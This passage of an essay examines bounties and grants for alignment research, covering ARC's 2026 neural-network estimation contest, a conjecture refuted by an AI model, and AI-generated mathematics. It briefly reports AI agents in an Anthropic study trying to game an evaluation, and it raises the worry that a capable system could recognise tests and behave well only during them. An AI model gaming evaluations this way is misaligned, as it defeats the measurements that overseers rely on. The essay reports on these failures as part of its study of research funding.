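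This design moved the difficult judgement to the end, when someone had to compare a theorem about intelligence with a model of value learning. It also brought back some judgement at the start, because ALTER encouraged people to send a research proposal if they were unsure whether their work was eligible, and Kosoy expected to be available to comment on well-written ones. Entrants who did this might get the kind of advice a grant applicant gets, but no money to live on. Their work also had to contribute to Kosoy's agenda, however good it was.

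Some proposed prizes have been far less specific. In an online discussion of a hypothetical prize for proving alignment impossible, a reader asked whether a proof that it is possible would also qualify, and was told that it should. Treating both answers equally is sensible, but a sponsor would first need a definition of alignment that both sides accepted, and most of the disagreement would probably be about that definition.

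### Terms for partial, negative and trivial answers

A sponsor who posts an exact conjecture has already judged that the definitions are right and the answer matters. These judgements can go out of date quickly. Wentworth and Lorell changed the definition in their main paper within months of posting the first bounty, and ARC relaxed the requirement behind its matrix questions in the same year it posted them. A deadline helps because the sponsor can reconsider the question before renewing the offer.

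Exact wording also has to be clear to the people who attempt the problem. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines "approximately determined" to mean that little uncertainty remains on average, and warns that this may not match other natural readings. Wentworth and Lorell still had to explain the term again during the second bounty after two misunderstandings.

Partial progress is easiest to reward when it can be measured by a number. An outside sponsor could have offered $500 for a constant of up to 3 in the first conjecture, $250 for one of up to 10, and $50 for any finite constant. Lorell's first proof would then have earned $50, with no argument about its importance. For the second bounty, Wentworth and Lorell instead said that they might divide the money according to how much each person's intermediate steps contributed. They hoped this would encourage people to share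 partial results, which a race for a single prize discourages, but someone has to judge each contribution.

The $10,000 bounty on Nadia's lemma could include terms like these:

| What someone submits | Payment | What the sponsor still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A proof or counterexample for the lemma as intended | $10,000 | Whether it is correct |
| A proof under an additional assumption | $2,000 if the assumption is on a list published beforehand | Which assumptions belong on the list |
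| An answer that works only because of a mistake in the definitions | $1,000, with $9,000 left for a corrected lemma | Whether the definitions really were mistaken |
| A serious error in a proof the sponsor has accepted | $500 | Whether the error is real |

The last payment would have rewarded Harwood and Gillen, whose work was more useful than many failed attempts at a proof. The third deals with answers that fit the problem's wording but not its intent. Someone who proves the lemma in three lines because of a careless definition of "blocking a correction" has found a real mistake and should receive some payment, but the sponsor would not want to spend the whole $10,000 on it.

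The same term gives the sponsor a $9,000 incentive to blame any unexpectedly short proof on a mistake in the definitions, even if the proof is simply a good one. The sponsor could promise to pay the full sum for any correct answer to the published wording, and accept the risk of occasionally paying for a trivial one. Otherwise an independent referee could decide whether the definitions were at fault, but the referee would have to know what Nadia's definition was supposed to capture, which can't be learned from a correct proof.

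## Whether a numerical score can replace the judge: ARC's 2026 estimation contest

A sponsor needs fewer special terms if a computer scores every entry and the lowest score wins. Nobody has to decide what partial progress is worth, and an entrant who doubts the result can rerun the test. In June 2026 ARC and AIcrowd opened a contest of this kind, the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random neural network and estimates the network's average outputs on random inputs. The entry with the smallest squared error for a fixed amount of computation wins.

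"White-box" methods make use of the weights, while "black-box" methods only run the network and look at its outputs. The rules allow both.

### Two ways to estimate an average

Consider a network with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, drawn independently from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of two hidden neurons passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. This rule, called ReLU, applies to every neuron in the contest's networks. A last neuron subtracts one hidden value from the other and applies the rule again:

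h₁ = max(0, X₁), h₂ = max(0, X₂), y = max(0, h₁ − h₂).

The true average of y is about 0.282. Estimating it by averaging y over N random inputs gives an expected squared error of 0.261/N, so the typical error is about 0.05 with 100 inputs and 0.005 with 10,000.

A method that works from the weights needs no inputs. Each hidden value has a variance of 0.341, so their difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If the difference followed a bell curve, the average of its positive part would be its standard deviation divided by √(2π), or 0.329. This is too high by 0.047, because both hidden values are zero a quarter of the time, making their difference exactly zero far more often than a bell curve allows. The shortcut takes a few steps of arithmetic and is about as accurate as 117 samples. Sampling becomes more accurate on average as samples are added, but repeating the shortcut doesn't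 reduce its error.

Improving on the shortcut requires tracking how the values depart from a bell curve. ARC's methods do this with cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the mean and variance, followed by measures such as lopsidedness. Each neuron in a wide network adds up many values, so the sums are closer to bell curves and a few cumulants are enough. But small errors build up from layer to layer in a deep network.

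### From random networks to dangerous behaviour

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ultimately wants to know whether a highly capable AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. It starts from a simple scheme in which developers build a detector for catastrophic outputs, search for inputs that make such outputs more likely, and train the model to make them less likely. But if the model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of finding no failures. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well during it.

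*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how estimates based on the weights might solve this problem. Developers would follow the network through training, use what they learn to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure without first having to see one, and then train the network to lower that estimate.

| Step | Why it is still a bet |
|---|---|
| Estimate the average output of a random network | ARC's methods beat sampling in wide networks but break down in deep ones |
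| Keep the estimate accurate as training changes the network | Good estimates are difficult even for tiny trained networks |
| Estimate the chance of a catastrophic output | The detector and the assumed range of inputs must cover the real dangers |
| Train the model to lower the estimated chance | The estimate might fall while the real danger stays the same |

The contest covers only the first step of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan. ARC compares this step to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step to be much harder. The plan also relies on ARC's conjecture that mechanistic methods can always match sampling. Hilton and colleagues report a counterexample, but it leaves the conjecture open.

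Several entrants would have preferred the contest to use trained networks, since those are the real goal. ARC's organisers replied that entrants could then use a lot of computing power before the contest to fit a predictor to those networks, which would be hard to beat with mechanistic methods. ARC chose a task further from its purpose partly because people could have won a contest on trained networks without producing the kind of method it wanted.

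The organisers had another reason to start with random networks. If no adequate method exists for these networks, ARC wants to find out soon and give up on the project. The contest is therefore partly a test of ARC's programme, although the announcement doesn't give a score at which ARC would stop.

### Why ARC could score this problem

In a footnote to the announcement, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes two earlier prizes, calling the ELK prize "more pedagogical" and the matrix questions "less central" to its agenda. ARC now thought it could make progress on some of its core problems by "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics", that is, trying small changes and keeping those that improve a number. It also wanted to see how far language models could get with such work and encouraged entrants to use them.

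ARC could use a numerical score because in 2025 it had reorganised its research around outperforming sampling, a goal it considered more concrete than its previous ones. Any method's error can be compared with that of sampling on the same network, whereas nobody could measure how close an ELK proposal came to an honest reporter. But ARC's researchers took four and a half years to get from the ELK report to a core problem that could be scored, and someone had to fund that work without knowing whether it would lead to one.

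### The score and the three rounds

The ranking uses a simple formula, in which C is the computation a program uses and B is its budget:

score = squared error × max(0.1, C/B).

A lower score is better. If a sampling program uses half as much computation, its squared error doubles and its score stays the same, as long as it uses at least a tenth of the budget. Entrants can therefore improve their scores only by getting more accuracy from each operation. AIcrowd's software counts operations instead of seconds, so using a faster computer doesn't improve the score.

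| Round | Network | Budget in operations | Prizes | Closed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 neurons wide, 8 layers | 68 billion | None | June |
| Phase 1 | 256 wide, 32 layers | 272 billion | $50,000 | 10 August |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 wide, 16 layers | 2.2 trillion | $100,000 | 17 October |

In every round, the compute budget was enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs. According to AIcrowd, the organisers used about 15,000 times as much computation for their reference answers, equivalent to roughly a billion inputs.

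Automatic scoring let the organisers handle far more entries than a human judge could. In the ELK contest, a researcher had to read each of 197 proposals. In Phase 1 of the estimation contest, a team could submit 50 programs a day and soon see how each one scored. The prize money was small for the number of entrants. The security engineer jamesrahenry, who came 133rd, counted 311 in Phase 1, which works out to about $160 each, or little more than five hours of Nadia's time. The ELK contest paid about $1,400 per proposal. Some entrants in the estimation contest made hundreds of submissions, so they must have been motivated by more than an average share of the prize money.

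### Sampling does best in Phase 1

ARC expected the best possible programs to avoid sampling entirely. The warm-up seemed to support this, as most leading entries extended ARC's own cumulant method and fed its estimates into trained networks. ARC then quadrupled the depth for Phase 1, hoping entrants would find better ways to analyse a deep network, but variations on sampling did best.

One of these variations uses the fact that doubling every input to such a network doubles every output, so the average depends only on how the network responds to inputs from different directions. Several teams replaced random inputs with a set of 66,048 directions that a mathematical construction spreads very evenly over a sphere.

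The gap between mechanistic entries and those that used sampling was large. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes a mechanistic entry that scored about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ and another, combining formulas with evenly spread samples, that scored 0.091 × 10⁻⁶, which is 18 times better. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* recounts how another team dropped its weight-based program for a sampler that scored 23 times better. According to jamesrahenry, one team replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with the exact value and calculated that it would still have come only about fifth.

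ARC did not accept this as the answer to its question. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) reports that ARC still expected cumulant methods to win in the long run and thought the many ways of sampling were less interesting for research. For Phase 2, the organisers made the network four times wider and half as deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains that they did this to make cumulant methods more competitive.

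The change probably decided which family of methods would win. In August jamesrahenry had measured the depth at which ordinary sampling overtakes the formulas. It rose from about 24 layers in networks 64 neurons wide to more than 48 in networks 1,024 wide, and the Phase 1 networks were almost exactly at that depth. The Phase 2 networks, with 16 layers, were shallow enough to clearly favor the formulas. In September the entrant 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that the weight-based methods now did about 200 times better than the kinds of sampling that had led Phase 1.

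ARC had good reasons for the change. Its theory is about wide networks, it had said in June that it expected to alter the setup, and another round of cleverer sampling would have taught it little about reading a network's weights. But a win for cumulant methods under these conditions is weak evidence for ARC's belief that the best methods for this kind of problem never sample. ARC also judged the research programmes in advance, much as a grantmaker would by declining to renew a successful sampling project. It had seen two lines of work, preferred the one that was behind, and set the terms for the next $100,000 to favour it.

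Some entrants thought the rules still didn't serve the contest's purpose. In the discussion of Bulzan's *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801*, another participant doubted that the metric was helping to solve the real problem and thought the Phase 1 incentives might have discouraged mechanistic methods. The participant suggested an easier network and a budget too small for sampling, which would have favoured the methods ARC wanted.

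### Policing the count

The score is meaningful only if the software counts everyone's computation in the same way. ARC's announcement warned that people could cheat the counter and told entrants not to. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026) reports that many programs nevertheless had artificially low counts, because the software undercounted some operations and programs could run some of their computation outside it. AIcrowd corrected how the software counted operations, regraded the affected entries, and closed the round ten days late. It did not disqualify people just for finding a gap in the counting, and several participants helped to fix the gaps. One of them reported a gap and flagged their own top-ten score as invalid.

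In Phase 2, AIcrowd banned all computation that the counter did not record, so a program that was allowed in Phase 1 could now lead to disqualification. Every entry went through automatic checks, and a person reviewed any case the checks could not settle. Even so, as the deadline approached, AIcrowd was planning another round of corrections and regrading before teams chose their final entries.

People had to make quite a few decisions to keep the automatic scoring fair. At the end of Phase 1, teams could nominate entries that the filters had rejected, and the organisers reviewed each case (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 submission selection & Phase 2 Launch date*, 2026). In Phase 2, the sponsor could rule that a file submitted as data did not count as data. 504aldo asked whether the rules allowed a well-known shortcut for multiplying matrices, and the sponsor confirmed six days later that they did. These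 decisions require technical knowledge and a sense of fairness, but not an opinion about alignment.

Overfitting was easier to deal with. Entrants could see their results on 50 public networks, and some tuned their programs to those networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, Binner pointed out an entry that behaved differently on the public and hidden networks. AIcrowd replied that only a final test on newly generated networks would decide the prizes. Memorising the public networks doesn't help a program in such a test, so nobody needs to judge the entrant's intentions.

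jamesrahenry's account shows that the public leaderboard could be badly wrong for a while. For most of Phase 1, its top scores were about a thousand times better than any published technique could explain. Other participants worked out what accuracy was mathematically possible and concluded that the scores could not be genuine. The organisers removed two entries when they recomputed the board.

### Improvements that add little understanding

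ARC can learn almost nothing about neural networks from an entry that follows every rule. 504aldo, who worked alone and was in about tenth place in September, published the score of each version. Over the last few versions, the score improved by 31%, falling from 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, although the estimates stayed practically the same. The gains came from more efficient matrix multiplication and memory management. Another entrant copied the program, changed one setting, and reported climbing 14 places. A third participant counted 13 exact copies under other people's names.

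Two teams independently found that multiplying a formula's estimates by about 0.992 improved the result threefold. According to jamesrahenry, nobody could explain why. Under the scoring formula, the constant scores the same as a new theory that gives the same improvement. An explanation would probably be much more useful to ARC than the constant, since researchers need to know whether the correction would also work in a trained network.

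ARC had foreseen this problem. It reserved $30,000 of the $150,000 in prize money for the best algorithmic contributions, $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2, and kept the choice of winners for itself. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) say that the prize goes to the method that most improves ARC's understanding of the problem. ARC was less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants, and indecipherable code written by language models.

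This arrangement gives the judge better evidence than ARC had in the ELK contest. ARC planned to begin with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries, perhaps the top ten, and look for new mechanistic ideas that had measurably improved the score. This would filter out ideas that sound good but do nothing. However, a shortlist based on scores is likely to leave out promising early-stage work. Team Puffi's mechanistic entry for Phase 1 scored 18 times worse than its other entry. A judge who read only the top ten might have missed the mechanistic entry, even though it came closer to what ARC had asked for.

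The discretionary prize also required judges to read reports, which numerical scoring does not. One Phase 1 report was 82 pages long. An AIcrowd organiser, who was not judging the prize, wrote that language models had clearly done most of the writing in many of the reports, and that a few more hours of human editing would have made them easier to review. An entrant proposed a ten-page limit.

jamesrahenry observed that the score prizes gave entrants the usual reason to keep their methods secret, while the contribution prize rewarded them for explaining their methods. One participant looked through 1,405 graded entries and found 864 that scored better than their own, almost all without explanation. ARC required every prizewinner to release their code under an open-source licence, so it would see the winning methods after the contest, but entrants could not learn from them before then.

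### What Phase 2 produced

504aldo published everything in September because first place was out of reach. 504aldo's program extends ARC's method of tracking the third cumulant, which measures how lopsided the values are. At the Phase 2 size, the full table of third cumulants has more than a billion entries. ARC's published method stores the table in pieces, but would still have needed 3.7 times the budget. 504aldo reorganised the calculation to use only a quarter of the budget. The program scored about 70 times better than a simpler example program that ARC had supplied to entrants.

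504aldo also found a way to include part of the fourth cumulant, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. The table this required was close to a multiple of one the program had already calculated, with a single multiplier for each layer. Using this pattern halved the error without extra computation. Nobody has explained why the pattern holds. Another team tested it and found that it mostly disappeared in the deeper layers, but they had measured a different quantity from 504aldo, partly because 504aldo's description was unclear. 504aldo then corrected the description. Claude wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction.

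This is the sort of progress ARC had hoped for, and it came from someone outside ARC in about a month. What the best entries did is less clear. Binner led in September with a score about half of 504aldo's. Binner's program was more accurate than 504aldo thought any version of the published approach could be, and 504aldo did not know how it worked.

The organisers planned to announce the results on 1 October, but after the extensions one entrant gave the date as 15 November. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public list of winners for either phase, so the September leaderboard and the entrants' own reports are the best evidence of which methods worked. Neither shows how the programs did on the new networks that decide the prizes, or which ideas ARC found useful. The organisers have promised a report with the final rankings and a classification of the methods, and they provisionally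 planned a workshop for 11 and 12 December at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

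## What a bounty buys when AI systems can solve stated problems

Many entrants in ARC's estimation contest had AI models write their programs. ARC also used an AI model to settle a question in its own theory, without offering a bounty.

### ARC's refuted conjecture

ARC's researchers conjectured a stronger version of their matching sampling principle, in which a mechanistic method could always beat random sampling by enough to keep the cumulative squared error finite. If the squared error after n samples is 1/n, the total reaches about 14 by the millionth sample and keeps growing without limit. If it is 1/(n × (ln n)²) instead, the total from n = 2 onwards never exceeds about 2.1. ARC calls an improvement of roughly this size a logarithmic speedup.

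Hilton and colleagues achieved this speedup in several cases. Their method for random logical formulas builds on ARC's earlier *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. A second method estimates the number that results from multiplying random tensors (tables with several dimensions) and summing over their shared indices. A third estimates the covariance of the outputs of a chain of linear operations, even for the hardest possible choice of operations.

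The stronger conjecture interested ARC because "mechanistic" has only an informal definition. If a mechanistic method could always beat sampling, researchers might have found such methods by searching for anything that beats sampling, a purely formal goal that AI systems are much better at pursuing. Even if the conjecture had been proved, though, the search could have turned up methods that aren't mechanistic. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which replace random inputs with evenly spread ones, often beat sampling in the same way without being mechanistic.

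After about six months, as ARC was about to release a paper on the conjecture, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample in a direct collaboration between the two organisations. The counterexample uses a long chain of random lookup tables. Once two paths through the same tables reach the same entry, they stay together, so a program can store some paths in advance and jump ahead when a new path meets one of them.

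ARC verified the counterexample in Lean, and its researchers studied it until they were confident that it was a fundamental obstacle rather than a loophole in the wording. They consider it only a small setback for their wider programme. They published the paper in roughly its original form, with an AI-generated summary of the counterexample in a footnote, because they no longer thought the topic was worth the time a proper account would take.

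The work had taken about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues now call this a strategic mistake, even given what they knew at the start, mainly because they could have predicted that AI systems had a good chance of soon solving such a formal problem. They have since put more effort into conceptual work, writing, and infrastructure for using more capable AI.

### What a public bounty would have added

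A bounty at the start of the project might have saved ARC most of that person-year if it had prompted someone to find the counterexample. It would also have reached people ARC didn't know. But the model that succeeded was not public, so most bounty hunters would have had to use weaker ones. GPT-6 Astra can readily reproduce a counterexample from the published summary, but this is much easier than finding one without the summary.

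The money would probably not have attracted OpenAI. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 of the company's AI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Institute's seven prize problems, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. OpenAI said it would not seek the $1 million prize for the solution. ARC got OpenAI's help by working with it directly, which might have been harder for a less established group.

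ARC would also have had to decide exactly what to pay for. The model disproved a version of the conjecture that counts only how many table entries a program looks up. The main conjecture counts all computation, and disproving it may also require assuming that some problem is hard to compute. Hilton and colleagues consider the main conjecture "very likely false". It would therefore have been unclear whether ARC owed a bounty for refuting the main conjecture, even though ARC learned what it needed to know from the counterexample.

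### A physics bounty after nineteen years

In 2007 the physicist Garrett Lisi offered $100 to anyone who could find sign errors in his online notes on mathematical physics. Nobody entered, and he forgot about the offer. In September 2026 an AI agent acting for someone called Arkadiy reported six errors to him by email. Lisi tells the story in *I Paid the Clanker* (2026), an article published by FQxI, a foundation that supports physics research.

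Lisi asked on social media whether to pay the agent, disqualify it for not being a person, or disqualify it because the errors had been introduced into the notes many years after the contest. He

decided to pay. His original offer seems to have addressed neither ground for disqualification. A sponsor who leaves an offer open for years should at least give it a closing date and state which version of the text it covers.

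At Nadia's rate, $100 pays for a little over three hours of work, which may explain why no physicist wanted to read some 50 notes closely for that amount. By 2026 there were more than 500 notes, but an AI agent could search them with little human effort. Asked about a rematch between humans and machines, Lisi said that people could no longer compete at mathematical fact-checking, and that anyone could find such errors by typing a short sentence into a leading AI model. He had been about to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on the notes himself but got distracted. The bounty therefore bought a search that Lisi could easily have run but hadn't.

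### Solving, checking and stating

Someone has to state a problem, solve it, and check the answer, and AI has lowered the costs of these steps by different amounts. In mid-2026 OpenAI solved ten problems whose main questions had gone at least a decade without progress. Willison (2026) reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that each solution cost less than $2,000 in model use. Willison also points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it spent as much on and failed to solve. If one attempt in ten succeeded, each solution would have cost up to $20,000 with the failed attempts included.

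| Problem | Solving | Checking | Stating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign errors in Lisi's notes | A search by one AI agent | Reading six short findings | Almost no work |
| Navier–Stokes problem | At least $10 million | At least two years of scrutiny under the Clay Institute's rules | Settled before 2000 |
| ARC's conjecture | About a person-year at ARC, then an internal OpenAI model | A Lean proof, and study to rule out a loophole | A formal stand-in for "mechanistic", which nobody has yet found |
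| Nadia's lemma | Perhaps a few thousand dollars | Minutes, if the proof is in Lean | About eight months of work on the definition |

Checking has become a bottleneck in mathematics generally. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts, according to MathHelm (2026), a forum for discussing such papers. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign mistake. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited volunteers to improve the write-ups, which can be hard to understand and have incomplete citations. Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that whoever proves a theorem should do this work, or at least explain which steps are new and which are well known.

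Funders have begun to pay for checking separately. The Simons Foundation (2026), a large supporter of mathematics, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with the rise of AI in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), the $15 million includes resources as well as money, and the foundation will choose what to support from proposals for workshops, conferences and other activities. These are grants, and a prize would be awkward here because a careful reader who finds no mistake has done useful work but has no discovery to submit.

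Alignment theory has a smaller scheme of this kind. The Alignment Journal, whose senior editors include Kosoy, pays its reviewers and gives them a bonus for early reviews. The bonus is based on speed, which is easy to measure, while editors judge the quality of each review.

Of the three tasks, stating a good problem is the hardest to pay for by result. The mathematicians behind First Proof, a test of AI systems on unpublished research questions, divide research into finding a big question, breaking it into smaller ones, and solving those. In The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), they explain that they tested only the last step because it is the easiest to measure.

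### What a Lean proof certifies

Machine-checked proof looks like an ideal test for payment because Lean checks every step, so a sponsor doesn't have to trust the entrant or follow the argument. The sponsor should still check that the entrant has not changed the statement or added an axiom, since anyone can "prove" a lemma by assuming it. A program can do both checks.

The definitions can still contain a mistake that Lean doesn't catch. Nadia might define "builds a successor" so that the first agent must have shut down before construction starts and must also still be running when it ends. No agent can meet both conditions, so her lemma that corrigible agents build only corrigible successors would be true only because there would be no successors. An AI system could prove it in a few lines, Lean would accept the proof, and the sponsor would owe $10,000 for a result that shows nothing about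 corrigibility.

A sponsor can reduce this risk by proving simple consequences of the definitions before posting the bounty. For example, at least one corrigible agent should be able to build a successor, and an agent that resists every correction should fail the definition. The first check would have exposed Nadia's mistake. But somebody has to think of the right checks, and a definition can pass all of them and still miss something important about corrigibility.

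ARC's counterexample shows how much judgement can remain after a valid proof. Lean verified that the counterexample worked, but ARC's researchers had to understand it before they could decide whether to abandon the idea or repair the wording. An outside referee would have needed to know why ARC wanted the conjecture.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. The institute responded in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) that the principles behind its rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It expects the path to human understanding to be arduous and sees no reason to hurry.

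An alignment funder may sometimes need only the answer. ARC, for example, dropped a line of research because of a counterexample that it has not properly written up. If Nadia's lemma were false, she too could start changing her definition as soon as Lean accepted a refutation. If it were true and she wanted to extend it to agents that learn, she would need to know which assumptions the proof relied on, and a long machine-written proof might not make that clear. A sponsor could therefore pay half the bounty for the Lean proof and half for an explanation that a referee finds clear.

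### Tasks with a score and tasks without one

AI systems can also do experimental alignment research if a computer can score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known failures to reduce, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Teams of five agents proposed training methods, tried them on small language models and shared their scores. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on larger models.

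The study collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. In all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents would thus have cost about $130 for 6.4 hours, not counting the computing power for training. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

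Chen and colleagues chose these failures because existing benchmarks could measure them, and they contrast them with tasks such as ELK, which are hard to supervise. A benchmark can score an agent's training method for reducing deception, but a person has to judge its ELK proposal and may overlook a flaw, such as the method telling people what they already believe. Running more agents would produce more proposals without making that person better at judging them.

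Building good benchmarks is a large part of the work. Methods that agents tuned to a single benchmark did not generalise, so the researchers needed three to five benchmarks for each failure, and they inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each benchmark. Their tests still had gaps. The winning methods made models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, but they passed the check for lost abilities because the drops were within the margin of error.

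In an earlier study, Anthropic had agents work on training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. For about $18,000, the agents recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision normally loses. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains disappeared in production and that some agents tried to game the evaluation. One agent ignored the weak model altogether after noticing that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually correct. Anthropic concluded that designing evaluations was replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research.

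### Whether cheap solving makes bounties stronger

On the optimistic view, bounties of the size alignment funders already offer can now pay for serious attempts. When an attempt cost $40,000 and had a 10% chance of success, a researcher needed a $400,000 prize to break even. If an attempt with the same chance costs $2,000, a $20,000 prize is enough. Far more people can afford to lose $2,000 than $40,000, so open prizes would also favour the wealthy less. A funder could post fifty lemmas and let anyone with access to a good model try to prove them.

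A funder can buy the same AI attempts that bounty entrants would make. If each run of a model costs $2,000 and independently has a 10% chance of solving the problem, the funder will spend $20,000 on average to get a solution. This is no more than the prize, and the funder doesn't have to deal with strangers' entries. The main economic argument for a bounty was that researchers know more than the funder about their own chances of success. If everyone uses the same public model, that advantage mostly disappears, and fifty entrants may each pay for the same failed attempt.

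A bounty still helps if some entrants have a better model than the funder's, know how to direct one well, or have an idea the model would not try. It also helps if the funder has no staff to run the search. These advantages seem real but smaller than the advantage bounties used to have, and they may shrink as models need less direction. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, agents did no better when they started from an experienced researcher's idea.

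If AI systems can solve stated problems cheaply, that also weakens the case for some milestone grants. The last $20,000 of Nadia's grant depended on settling her lemma, and with a 60% chance of success she needed about $33,300 to break even. If a $2,000 AI run had the same chance, the break-even figure would be about $3,300. A funder would do better to spend the rest on the definition, on testing it, and on working out what the answer implies, which are mostly the parts of her year's work that no bounty could specify.

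However, theorists still need to do some of the solving themselves. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. Much of that understanding comes from failed proofs. ARC's researchers spent their person-year partly on building estimators for special cases, which presumably helped them recognise that the counterexample was more than a loophole. If a funder paid only for definitions, there might be nobody able to write good ones after a few years.

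The case for advance funding in alignment theory seems to be growing stronger, because the scarce work is increasingly work that a sponsor can't describe beforehand. Bounties are still useful for exact questions whose answers would change what someone does next, provided that the answers are easy to check and the sponsor has already tried the obvious AI models.

### Floods of wrong entries

AI systems that can easily produce solutions can also easily produce wrong answers. In First Proof's first round, AI models together solved perhaps eight problems but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", according to a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. For the second round, the organisers tested only four systems and paid experts to grade the answers. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers,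 told Scientific American that grading an AI-generated solution was a "painful, thankless task". Harvard FAS reports that the team considered human referees essential because AI systems take unusual routes and can invent answers.

A bounty gives people a reason to submit even poor attempts. If generating an entry costs $5 and the prize is $10,000, entering is worthwhile whenever the chance of winning is above 0.05%. At that level there would be nearly 2,000 wrong entries for each right one. If a referee paid at Nadia's rate needed five hours per entry, reading them would cost about $300,000. A tired referee might also accept a bad proof. If the chance of wrongly accepting each bad entry were 1%, 100 of them would have a 63% chance of producing at least one mistaken payment. Even careful experts can miss errors, as Wentworth and Lorell did in their own proof about natural latents.

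An entry fee of $150 would cover the referee's time and raise the break-even chance to about 1.6%, leaving roughly 64 wrong entries for each right one. The fee would hardly deter someone with a strong proof, especially if the sponsor refunded it to the winner. The fee works less well when entrants misjudge their chances, and someone who can't follow a proof may trust a model's confident claim that it is correct.

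Requiring a Lean proof is more effective where the problem allows it, since a computer can reject 2,000 bad proofs for very little money. The requirement is also getting easier to meet as AI systems improve at turning written proofs into formal ones, a change covered in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. It would have been useless for ELK, because nobody could state formally what counted as a solution. Switching to grants doesn't prevent a flood of AI-written submissions either, as Harms found with applications that AI had largely written.

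Funders could also offer prizes for good problem statements. A sponsor might pay $5,000 for a formal definition that passes published checks, and another $10,000 if an answer to a question about it later changes how a research group works. Under the Clay Institute's rules, an award may already include people who did crucial earlier work, as theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out on the social network Mathstodon. The commenter imagined the Navier–Stokes prize going to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose programme had led to the solution.

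ARC's conjecture might have earned the second payment despite being false, because the counterexample changed what ARC worked on. The judges would then have had to decide whether to reward a question that ARC itself thinks it spent too much effort on. AI systems can also write thousands of problem statements, and Lean can check whether each one is well formed but not whether it is worth answering.
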